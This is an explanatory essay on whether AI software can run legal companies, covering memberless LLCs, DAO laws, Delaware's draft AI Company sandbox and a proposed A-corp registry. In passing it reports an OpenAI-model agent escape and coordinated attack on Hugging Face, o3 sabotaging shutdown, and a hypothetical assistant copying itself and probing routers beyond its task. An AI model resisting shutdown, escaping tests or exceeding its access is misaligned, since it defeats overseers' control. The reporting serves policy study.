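LoPucki doubts that the requirements for human officers achieve much. In most of the countries he studied, owners can dismiss a director or representative at will and hire a nominee instead. He found two people who had each held more than 4,000 directorships. He thought only Swiss and Chinese law gave the required humans an independent role.

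### Scherer's objection and Bayern's reply

Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejected Bayern's reading of the American statutes. As Bayern describes the objection, Scherer thinks courts would refuse to let an LLC continue after its only member left, even if a statute's wording could be stretched to allow it. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". In a sentence Bayern quotes, Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also argues that the statutes are written for companies run by members or managers, and that a company run only by software would be an absurd result that no legislature intended.

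Bayern reasonably answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same New York statute lets an LLC survive for months without members. Virginia goes further, letting people form an LLC before it has any members and setting no default deadline for adding one. The model act also allows an LLC to start without members.

These laws are weaker evidence that legislatures accept permanently ownerless companies, because they exist mainly for shelf companies, which are expected to get an owner later. The vending machine company would never have one. Bayern acknowledges this difference but says Scherer's textual arguments would rule out both kinds of company.

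Bayern also argues that courts would face the question too late to do much about it. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot runs the company. Bayern asks what the neighbors could sue over, and who would benefit if a judge undid the sale. But a court could leave the sale alone and still order the company to close. It would be harder to decide who should receive the $390,000, since the company has no members.

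Bayern adds that dissolution doesn't immediately end an LLC. It can still own property and sue while it winds up, which may take years. However, winding up means paying debts and closing the business, which leaves a program little room to keep trading.

If courts insisted on members, Bayern thinks founders could formally meet the requirement. Two LLCs could be each other's only member, or an LLC could have human members whose agreement made it practically impossible for them to overrule the software. LoPucki calls Bayern's original reading of the New York and model statutes "questionable", but he accepts that the paired companies would work. Scherer's objection therefore applies more strongly to the memberless LLC than to companies whose members have no real control. Bayern cites no court decision on either kind of software-run LLC, so the dispute is still about how judges would rule.

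### The case for giving AI a legal form

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, started from the possibility Bayern raised in their 2023 *Science* article, "Artificial intelligence and interspecific law". They argued that the legal system is readier for AI agents than many people believe, and that putting an agent inside a company could make the agent safer. An injured customer would have a company to sue, and developers would have a reason to train agents to follow the law.

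In a shorter piece for general readers, Gervais and Nay emphasize the role of insurance. Businesses usually require their trading partners to carry liability insurance, so an AI that had to keep its LLC insured would have an incentive to understand and follow the law. Bayern's later book, *Autonomous Organizations*, also presents companies without people as more of an opportunity than a threat.

The insurance argument is reasonable for a company that wants to trade openly. It assumes that the company discloses that it has no human controller, because an insurer can't price a risk it doesn't know about. It also assumes that the software must stay insured to achieve its goals. A program built to commit fraud might not need an insured partner, or might run the company for a few months and abandon it.

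### Which companies software could control

LoPucki drew the opposite conclusion from Bayern's work. He uses "algorithmic entity" for a company in which software makes the decisions without human participation and the creator can no longer change that software. A company doesn't qualify if its owner follows an AI's advice every day but could stop at any time.

LoPucki's first claim is that the LLC is only one of many legal forms open to such software. Bayern had excluded corporations because their directors must be human. But Delaware requires a corporation to have a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's own charter. LoPucki tested this with BA 230 Corporation, the company that stayed in good standing without naming a director. Its charter provided for management by an LLC instead of a board, and Delaware accepted the filing.

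Delaware's filing office did not object in the experiment, but that doesn't show that a Delaware judge would uphold the arrangement, and LoPucki was still in charge of BA 230. Other scholars do support his reading of the statute. He also found similar openings in the model corporation act that most states follow, which lets shareholders agree to abolish the board, and in partnership laws that allow every partner to be a company.

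The eight foreign jurisdictions he studied were less permissive. All required a company to have owners, although these could be other companies, and five required human representatives. He also conceded that software would struggle to control a company listed on a US stock exchange. Anyone with more than 5% of the shares must disclose their identity, so software could hide its control only through securities fraud.

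He also argues that such companies could escape a ban by changing charter states, and that governments that don't know who controls ordinary companies can't tell which ones have no human controller.

### Why LoPucki expects crime to come first

A program could already steal without a company, for example by locking people's files and demanding a ransom in Bitcoin, but LoPucki argues that it would have trouble spending the money. It would need an identity to lease an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. Using a false human identity is itself a crime, and the fraud may be exposed when somebody asks to meet the person. A company would give the program a lawful identity, and nobody finds it strange when different employees speak for a company.

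LoPucki expects crime to be the first important use because that is where software has the greatest advantage over a human. Software has no sympathy for its victims unless someone designs it to act as if it did. Nobody can shame it or threaten it with prison, and it can copy itself. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If the software forms a company in each, one would survive on average. The chance that at least one survives is about 65% if the ten governments decide independently, but much lower if they act together.

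These are good reasons to think that a criminal company run by software would be hard to deter, but weaker reasons to think that many people would create one. Most criminals want money for themselves, and a company that escapes its creator's control may stop paying them, though terrorists and saboteurs might not mind. LoPucki gives no example of an algorithmic entity that has committed a crime, so his forecast rests on comparing incentives.

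A government can also stop a company without deterring it. LoPucki accepts that a government can still seize a company's local assets, such as a server or a warehouse full of goods, even when it has nobody to arrest.

### Four changes he thought necessary and unlikely

LoPucki proposed four legal changes to prevent or control algorithmic entities:

1. Governments would regulate advanced AI directly by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
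2. The law would prohibit software from controlling a legal entity.
3. Every entity would have to disclose its beneficial owners.
4. Countries would automate their cooperation so that investigators could trace money across borders in real time, which would require changes to treaties.

He thought these changes would be "difficult or impossible to make in time to prevent catastrophe". Limits on programming could weaken military systems and slow innovation. A ban on software control would require amendments to thousands of entity laws, and any government that acted alone would lose business to the others. Disclosure would expose not only software but also tax evaders and corrupt officials, some of whom have the influence to resist it. He also suggested that profitable algorithmic entities might join the debate. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that corporations may spend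 money to influence elections, and a company run by software could claim the same right.

Bayern had been much less worried, writing that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked his idea. An amendment would be easy to write, though LoPucki has a point that founders could then choose another state. But governments that sell charters sometimes tighten their rules. In 2015 the parliament of Britain, which LoPucki calls a major exporter of companies, voted to ban companies from serving as directors altogether. That ban had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote two years later.

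Congress also required companies to disclose their owners, which LoPucki had thought unlikely, although the Treasury later exempted American companies. His list is most convincing as a description of what complete control would take. Governments could reduce the danger with less, for instance by making it risky for people to act on behalf of a company whose controller they can't identify.

### What AI agents can do now

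LoPucki's examples of capable software were programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of Watson, IBM's quiz program, might cost $500,000 to $1 million. Software to run a simple business would have been cheap at the time, but it could not have adapted to unexpected events.

Anyone can now rent an AI agent that writes emails, compares suppliers, places orders and tries another plan when one fails. Early attempts to run a business this way were shaky. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

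In April 2026 Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on that experiment, opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. It gave an AI agent called Luna a budget and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. Bayern had imagined his vending machine program doing this kind of work, including paying humans for tasks it could not do itself.

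Luna didn't need a company of its own. Andon Labs signed the lease, legally employs the staff, and can overrule or replace Luna, so Andon Market is not an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. It shows that software can now do much of the daily work of running a small business, which was still speculative in 2018. It also shows that the legal side is simple when a human-owned company is willing to take responsibility.

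### Does software need a company if a person will front for it?

Bayern raised this point in defense of his idea. He argued that a memberless LLC lets software do little that it couldn't already do "with a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". An owner can follow a program's every instruction without customers knowing.

LoPucki replied that the human collaborator makes the arrangement safer for everyone else, because a person may refuse to order a killing or may stop when the police call. Bayern noted that a sole owner can also rewrite the operating agreement and keep the money. Software that operates through an LLC therefore depends on the owner's continued cooperation, unless the LLC has no members.

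But the software could get much of the same freedom by hiring a person who has a title but no power. LoPucki's definition includes companies like this, as long as the human has neither the right nor the ability to control the program. His worry therefore doesn't depend on whether Bayern is right about the 90-day rule. Even if every state required LLCs to have a human member, a program could still try to pay someone to be one. The requirement would at least give police someone to question and might give prosecutors someone to charge.

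### Is one permissive state enough?

Bayern and LoPucki both argue that a software-run company needs only one government to accept it. This is largely right about the company's legal existence, but the company might still be unable to do business, since a charter doesn't oblige a bank to open an account or a landlord to sign a lease.

Similar distrust had already hurt West Virginia's charters and probably the English companies with £1 of capital. If a small island became known for companies that nobody controlled, banks elsewhere could refuse all of its companies at little cost.

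Banks and customers can refuse to deal with a software-run LLC only if they can tell it apart from other companies. They could not do so if it came from Delaware or New York, because it would have the same kind of charter as millions of ordinary businesses, and its operating agreement would be a private document that outsiders rarely see. LoPucki's argument is therefore most worrying when the permissive state is also respectable.

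Banks have the best chance of noticing that a company has no human controller, because a new customer without a beneficial owner would have to disclose that or lie. Bayern pointed out that a program can use digital currency to avoid banks for some purposes. Many landlords and suppliers still want ordinary payments, however, so a software-run company that sold only online services would be the hardest to exclude.

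### Would an owner give up control?

Few business owners would give away a profitable company, but Bayern thinks some people might, because programmers already write free software and donors already fund cooperatives and charities. One example in the 2017 article is a wealthy founder who wants to preserve an online archive forever and trusts software to do it more than a future board of trustees. LoPucki adds motives such as terrorism, harassment of an enemy, or the kind of curiosity that leads people to release computer viruses.

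He also thinks founders might give up control to escape responsibility. If a program commits a crime that its creator didn't foresee, prosecutors may be unable to prove intent. Bayern is more skeptical that giving up control would protect founders from civil claims. Limited liability doesn't shield people from claims over their own carelessness, so a victim could still sue a designer who had released a dangerous system. He concludes that a selfish developer would have little reason to use an LLC. Both could be right, since a prosecutor usually has to prove more than a victim who sues.

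A founder might try to give up control but keep the income by programming the software to send them the profits. Investigators could then trace the payments, and a court might well treat the recipient as the owner.

Even if the founders walk away, someone may later claim what they left behind. LoPucki notes that some courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners even though it never issued shares, so founders or their heirs could try to take the company back. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) observes that property law can give abandoned property to a new owner when nobody can trace the old one, and that AI systems able to copy and govern themselves complicate this rule.

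Owners may leave LLCs without a human controller more often through neglect than by deliberately giving up control. The sole owner of a small online business could die or lose interest while a software agent kept filling orders and paying bills. In states that follow the model act, the company would dissolve after 90 days without a member, but somebody would first have to notice that the member was gone. In Delaware, the state would have little reason to ask who was in charge if the software agent kept paying the LLC's annual tax and the registered agent's fee.

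## Statutes for software-run companies, from Wyoming to Delaware

Bayern found a way to fit software-run companies into statutes that were not written with software in mind. Several legislatures have since provided for such companies deliberately, first with statutes for organizations that run on a blockchain and now with a Delaware draft for companies managed by AI agents.

### Laws for blockchain organizations

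A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to carry out its decisions. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep in common so that no single operator can alter it. The program carries out fixed steps when certain conditions hold. For example, 200 investors might pool their money and agree that a smart contract will pay for any project a majority approves. The program then counts the votes and sends the money without a treasurer's signature.

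Investors in a DAO without a charter risk personal liability, because courts can treat people who do business together for profit as partners. In 2023 a federal court in California let a lawsuit go ahead on this theory against holders of voting tokens in a DAO called bZx, after hackers had stolen its users' money. A charter removes most of that risk, so DAOs were natural customers for states that sell charters.

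Vermont acted first, and since 2018 it has let an LLC run some or all of its governance on a blockchain. The company still has members, and its operating agreement must describe its purpose, voting procedures and response to a security breach.

Wyoming went further in 2021 with a law under which a DAO registers as a kind of LLC with a label such as "DAO" in its name. The original law let a DAO declare itself "algorithmically managed", which put the smart contract in charge instead of the members. The DAO had to identify the contract publicly, make sure people could still change it, and appoint a registered agent in Wyoming. A 2022 amendment slightly moderated the law by making the members the default managers, alone or together with smart contracts.

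Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 for organizations managed by members or by a smart contract. The Marshall Islands opened its own LLC form to DAOs that year, with a private company, MIDAO, handling registrations. Utah followed in 2023 with a separate legal form.

These laws required little human contact beyond a registered agent, but the companies still have owners. The 200 investors decide what to fund, and the program carries out their vote. The charters also did not protect companies from national regulators. American CryptoFed DAO became the first company under Wyoming's law in July 2021, and by November the Securities and Exchange Commission was trying to stop it from registering two digital tokens.

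Delaware's proposal differs from the blockchain laws because it would let AI agents be managers (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). An agent does more than carry out a vote, since its owner sets the goal and the agent chooses the suppliers, the prices and what to do when something fails.

### How Delaware came to write its draft

In July 2025 Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a joint resolution to develop an AI "sandbox", a program in which companies test something new under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Delaware News' announcement, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), acknowledged that the sandbox would need further legislation. According to Government Technology, the state's AI Commission wanted to start with corporate governance because so many corporations are incorporated there.

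In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to ordinary money. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox plan, Spotlight Delaware reports. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create both the sandbox and a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

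Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, presented the plan in *Fortune* that July with John Nay, whose *Science* article with Daniel Gervais had argued for putting AI agents inside companies. Nay is now chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds laws and regulations into AI systems and leads the partnership working out how industry will take part. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would oversee the program and that Nay founded the company developing it. The Department of State declined to tell reporters whether it pays Norm Ai, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

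The state also has a financial motive. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, more than three times what an LLC pays. At that rate, Delaware would need about 20,000 AICs to add 1% to what it earned from its corporate business in fiscal 2025. A temporary test will not produce that many, so the revenue would have to come later. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the form into permanent law if the tests go well.

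### Getting into the sandbox

Suppose Larkspur wants an AI agent to run a business that licenses its software to other companies. Only entities organized under Delaware law are eligible, so Larkspur could apply directly if it had a Delaware charter, but would first have to set up a Delaware subsidiary if it had converted to Nevada law. The draft's company chapter would also allow an individual to own an AIC, but its sandbox chapter does not let individuals apply, so that option could matter only if the AIC form continues after the sandbox ends.

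Larkspur's application would have to cover:

- what the agent will do, how it will benefit the public, and what risks it creates for customers and for everyone else;
- how Larkspur will end the test, including in an emergency;
- any criminal convictions, civil judgments or regulatory actions involving Larkspur or its key staff;
- proof that both Larkspur and the new company have enough capital;
- every Delaware law, regulation or license requirement from which it wants an exemption.

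Larkspur would also have to swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate the agent. A company that kept this promise would not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because a human could still stop the software. But the draft does not require anyone to test that ability before admission.

The secretary of state would have ten business days to review the application, and a committee would normally decide within 30 calendar days of filing, with one extension of up to 30 more. That is little time to judge an unfamiliar AI system. The committee would mainly judge the paperwork, since under the draft it would consider whether the application shows an adequate understanding of the product and a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate" it while protecting customers.

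Ten people would vote: the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the AI Commission, four people chosen by the governor (two lawyers and two AI specialists), and two chosen by the secretary of state. The governor also appoints the secretary of state, so seven of the ten would owe their seats directly or indirectly to the governor, and six votes would be enough to admit a company. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

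The exemptions would have limits. Larkspur could ask to be exempt from any Delaware rule, but the agency in charge of that rule could veto the exemption, and the committee would have to accept the veto. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full, and participants could still face civil damages. Delaware also can't waive federal law or California's. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, and his colleague Allan Kyle could not tell Spotlight Delaware which exemptions companies would want. That makes the power hard to evaluate and casts some doubt on how badly anyone needs it.

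### The humans an AIC must have

An AIC would have exactly one member and would dissolve if it lost that member, so nobody could use the new form to create Bayern's memberless LLC. One AIC could not own another, which would also rule out the simplest version of his paired companies.

The draft would put the member's name on the public certificate of formation, which Delaware does not require for LLCs. The certificate would also state the company's purpose and that an AI agent manages it, and the company's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase. A bank or supplier could therefore recognize an AIC at once, which it can't do with an ordinary LLC that follows a program's instructions.

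However, the member could be a Delaware LLC whose own owners are hidden. If Nora controlled Larkspur through Heron and Plover, the certificate would name Larkspur, and nobody would have to name her. The application form must ask for the applicant's details and a human point of contact, who could be an employee with no say in the business. The committee could ask for more, but the draft does not require the name of a beneficial owner.

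The company's registered agent would need the name of another human contact, the "member representative". Under stricter rules than usual, each agent would have to serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and keep a staffed office in Delaware, so a program could not easily set up its own agent to receive lawsuits and ignore them.

The AI agent would control the company day to day. The draft defines this agent as software that acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The agent would have to record every action it takes. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

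The draft also addresses a problem LoPucki raised, that it is hard to prove what a program knew or intended. Under the draft, an AIC is presumed to know any fact that its agent holds or can derive from its training, and the agent is presumed to intend the consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. If the agent told a customer that Larkspur's software met a security standard when its own files showed otherwise, the customer would not have to prove what went on inside the program. These presumptions don't extend to the owner, so they make it easier to win against the AIC than to collect from Larkspur.

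### When the owner would have to pay

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The shield depends on the AIC being "adequately capitalized". The AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum.

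Suppose she sets it at $100,000. Larkspur's AIC has $200,000 in cash, no other assets, and $60,000 in debts, so it passes the numerical tests. Its agent then deletes a customer's database, and a court awards the customer $2 million.

Because the AIC had enough capital when the agent made the mistake, the customer could not make Larkspur pay merely by arguing that the AIC was Larkspur's instrument or agent. On this reading, the customer collects part of the $200,000, and Larkspur loses only what it put into the AIC. Larkspur would be liable for the rest if it had used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it knew or should have known that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to include violations that the owner should have recognized. Larkspur could also be liable under other laws for its own conduct, such as carelessness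 in building the agent.

But the draft also says the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty. After the award, the AIC owes $2.06 million and needs more than $2.16 million in assets to meet the test again, so Larkspur would have to add more than $1.96 million. If courts applied this clause literally, the customer would be paid in full and the shield would protect Larkspur from very little. Larkspur would reply that under the draft, members aren't liable for the company's debts, or it might dissolve the AIC and argue that its duty to add capital had ended. The draft does not reconcile these provisions.

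Critics' disagreement about the shield reflects this conflict. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton doubted an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. The contribution clause is one good reason for such doubt. If courts read the clause narrowly, however, Baker's objection is stronger, because an owner whose company caused a $2 million injury could lose only $200,000.

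Larkspur could also reduce its risk by creating a Delaware LLC to own the AIC. The LLC would have to show it had enough capital when it applied, but the duty to add more, which is the strictest rule in the draft, would fall on the LLC and not on Larkspur. The customer would then have to persuade a court to pierce the LLC's veil.

Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the state wants to protect wrongdoers. "We're not trying to shield liability," she told Bloomberg Law, according to WHYY, adding that the aim is to define where liability falls. Her denial is hard to reconcile with her drafter's account of why companies would apply. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worried about "outsourcing liability" and called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said the state had no overall plan to deal with the harm such companies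 could cause.

### Customers and bystanders

An AIC in the sandbox could do business only with other entities. Larkspur's AIC could license software to a hospital but not sell anything to a patient. Luna's gift shop in San Francisco and Bayern's vending machine business could not be AICs.

Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that the owner has a liability shield, that Delaware does not endorse the product, when the test will end, and where to complain. A customer that went ahead would agree to bring any dispute over the transaction in Delaware's Court of Chancery, so a California hospital would have to sue on the other side of the country. The chief justice would sit on the admitting committee and also leads the court that hears appeals from Chancery. The draft lets the chief justice send a designee instead, but this only partly avoids the conflict.

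These protections suit people who choose to deal with an AIC but do less for everyone else. If the agent leaked the hospital's patient records, the patients would have had no notice or choice. Larkspur would have had to describe such risks in its application, and patients could sue, but the committee's main test is only whether the plan protects customers.

### Secret records and limited appeals

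Almost nothing except the certificate of formation would be public. Under the draft, Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not cover records that participants submit to regulators. Reporters could learn that Larkspur owned an AIC, but not which risks it had predicted or what had gone wrong. Regulators could still share the records with other government agencies, grand juries and the state auditor. Secrecy might encourage companies to report failures frankly, and some applications would contain trade secrets, but neither reason requires hiding the whole application.

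The committee would not have to follow Delaware's usual procedures for making regulations, and neither applicants nor outsiders could appeal its decision to admit or reject a company. The secretary of state could suspend a test immediately on reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was breaking the law or harming the state's interests, and could order the AIC to dissolve. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which she chairs. These rules would give the state unusually strong control over companies in the program.

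Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. They might have to vote on an extension with little public evidence, because interim reports are optional and the committee could take six months after the last test to publish its final report. If a test ran until the sandbox closed, that deadline would fall after the act had expired. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write, however, that the closing date will leave the legislature with a full record for deciding what to do next.

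### Could an AIC leave Delaware?

The draft's company chapter has no procedure for merging an AIC, converting it to another form or moving it to another state. Companies get these powers from statutes, so an AIC probably could not follow Datadog to Nevada by filing a certificate of conversion. However, Delaware's LLC statute accepts conversions from almost any other kind of entity. If that includes an AIC, the company could become an ordinary LLC and then leave the state as any other LLC can.

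Delaware would control an AIC only as long as its owner wanted to keep that legal form. Larkspur could still have the AIC sell its contracts and software to a Nevada LLC, pay its debts and dissolve. It could also stop the test and let the same agent run an LLC that Larkspur already owns. The draft would then end the AIC's special status, but it would not stop the agent from working.

Delaware cannot require other states to recognize AICs, and the draft does not try to. It provides that Delaware law governs an AIC's internal affairs and its member's liability for the AIC's debts. Other states would normally apply Delaware law to internal affairs, under the internal affairs doctrine, but they might resist applying it to the member's liability if an AIC injured one of their residents. The draft acknowledges that another state's law may apply to such injuries. It also lets the committee make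 agreements with other regulators so that participants can operate outside Delaware.

### Stricter than an LLC, but optional

The draft is stricter than Delaware's LLC law on most points:

| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| State approval | None beyond filing | Committee decision |
| Owner's name on public record | No | Yes, but it may be another company |
| Minimum capital | None | Amount set by the secretary of state |
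| Customers | Anyone | Entities only |
| Record of decisions | Up to the company | Every action by the agent |
| Annual tax | $300 | $1,000 |
| Duration | Indefinite | Test of up to 24 months |
| Exemptions from Delaware rules | None | Possible |

It is more lenient because it offers exemptions and blocks some arguments that an injured customer could otherwise use to hold the owner liable. It would also establish that an agent may legally manage the company, while an LLC's owner has only scholars' opinions to rely on for that point. A developer might value that certainty when dealing with cautious banks and customers.

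Supporters think supervised tests are better than letting agents do business unobserved. Callahan argues that agents are already making deals and that no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail, and that without an American legal home the activity would move offshore or to anonymous systems that courts can't reach. They conclude that Delaware should offer the charter itself. LoPucki also doubted that a ban would work, but he saw this as a reason for alarm.

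Their case is reasonable for companies that would have used an agent anyway and choose to apply. The state would get logs and early warning of failures, and its judges might have to decide what an agent knew. But the draft does not stop anyone from letting an agent run an ordinary LLC without capital requirements, logs or disclosure. A fraudster would choose the LLC, and so might an honest founder who wanted to sell to the public. The tests would mostly show how agents behave when careful owners know the state is watching. Callahan also overstates the present gap in accountability, since a company that uses an agent can usually be sued for what the agent does. Andon Labs, for example, could be sued over Luna's shop.

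The blockchain laws and the AIC draft confirm LoPucki's expectation that charter states would compete for software-run companies. They fit less well with his expectation that competition would remove the rules, since Wyoming required smart contracts that people could change, and Delaware would require an owner, capital and an off switch. But neither state had to loosen its ordinary LLC law to attract this business, because Bayern's route was already open or nearly open there. A charter state loses little business by adding conditions to a new form if companies that dislike them can use its older forms.

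### The congressional inquiry

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the AIC. According to TechSpot, he wanted details about safety assessments and industry's role in the plan, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), which summarizes a report by Ars Technica, says he argued that AICs would help human owners avoid responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by AI. He also feared that companies were using state AI programs to shape regulation against their competitors. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

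Comer's point about industry influence is stronger than his point about liability. Norm Ai's role is publicly known, but its terms have not been disclosed. His liability point is weaker because an owner who wants to avoid responsibility can already use an LLC, and a federal law aimed only at the AIC would not change that. Congress could close both the AIC and LLC routes by setting rules for any company an AI agent manages, whatever its legal form or the state that chartered it.

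According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by November 19. Lawmakers return in January 2027, and the bill would need three-fifths of each house because it creates a tax. WHYY describes the proposal as the first of its kind in the nation. Some other states have instead barred AI systems from legal personhood. An AIC would not conflict with such a ban on its face, because the legal person would be the company and not the agent.

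## Proposals to identify AI-run companies wherever they are chartered

Under Delaware's draft, AI agents could still run ordinary LLCs unnoticed, and LoPucki's proposed ban on software control would work only if governments could find the companies that software controls. The most detailed proposal for finding them, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), would eventually require every AI agent that deals with the public to act through a registered company with a human owner.

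### Which AI did it?

The article opens with an imagined case in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up slow home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and works with cheap open-source agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

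Investigators would need two kinds of information. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, the person an AI agent was working for, so that a court can ask whether that person was careless or dishonest. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, where an agent is a collection of software that pursues a consistent set of goals, however many programs or computers it uses.

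Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because suing a human may not work if the person is abroad, broke or blameless. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, they point out, it might make sense to hold Walmart liable, but it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no human reviews. They argue that a fine can work if losing money makes it harder for the software to reach its goal, without claiming that software feels fear or pain.

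The fine also has to fall on the right agent. In the article's example, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one is also useless, and she may give her property to her sister before a court can take it. The law should treat twins like these as a single agent.

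AI agents can behave like the devoted twins. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that OpenAI described agents adopting each other's goals. Thin identity was easy to establish because the agents all belonged to one company's test, but it is much harder to say whether 700 agents or a single agent attacked Hugging Face.

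### How an A-corp would work

The article's solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally have limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if, for example, they had given the company too little capital.

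Suppose Nora, who hid her ownership of Larkspur behind two foreign companies, now openly sets up an A-corp to sell software.

1. She registers the company. The registry records her as the owner and stores a public key, a code that anyone can use to check the company's digital signatures.
2. She gives an AI manager the matching private key, which produces those signatures.
3. The manager copies itself and gives each copy a token, or limited permission. One copy may only read emails, while another may spend up to $100.
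4. When the second copy orders a $90 part, the supplier's software checks the token against the registry. An order for $900 would fail, like a card payment over the limit.

The supplier doesn't need to know how many copies exist or whether it dealt with the same one yesterday. Anything done with a valid credential counts as the company's own act, so the A-corp can't blame a rogue copy. In an ordinary sale, the supplier doesn't need to learn Nora's name, but investigators could trace the token to the manager and then to her.

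*How to Count AIs* avoids counting copies, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each one and limiting how many an agent may create and for what purpose. The original agent's software would not pass on transactions for an unregistered copy. This would give investigators a more exact record, but the registry would have to keep up with copies that might exist for only a few seconds.

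Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The law would therefore have to require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

### Why the software might keep to one company

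An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and under this plan the A-corp would hold both, so the AI manager would have a reason to protect the company. It would give broad permissions only to software that shared its goals, and would monitor the rest. If a manager trusted the wrong software, that software would spend the company's money on something else, and the company would fail. Over time, most surviving A-corps would be ones that acted consistently, so the law could treat each as one agent without examining its software.

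Human firms work in much the same way, so the argument is plausible for a company with valuable assets and long-term plans. It is weaker for a program that commits one fraud and disappears. There is also little evidence that AI agents respond to legal penalties. The article points out that agents already adapt to costs and obstacles, and it invites skeptical readers to try an online simulation, but it reports no measurements from the simulation.

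Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment that creates a difficulty for their plan. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models may care what happens to their copies. They say their plan would work whether or not models care, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp".

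If a copy of the AI runs another company, the two are like devoted twins, and bankrupting one may not deter the other. According to the article, the cost of registering and funding extra A-corps should discourage using copies to run several companies. But ordinary LLCs are cheap, so an A-corp would have to cost far more than an LLC for the expense to matter to a company facing a large fine.

### If one government sells A-corps without the safeguards

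LoPucki worries about lightly regulated jurisdictions; a small country could, for example, sell A-corps without recording their owners. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues respond that customer pressure, together with legal conditions on access to American markets and computing power, can reduce the problem. They also suggest that countries recognize each other's A-corps only if these meet minimum standards, and they expect other governments to follow if the major economies act first.

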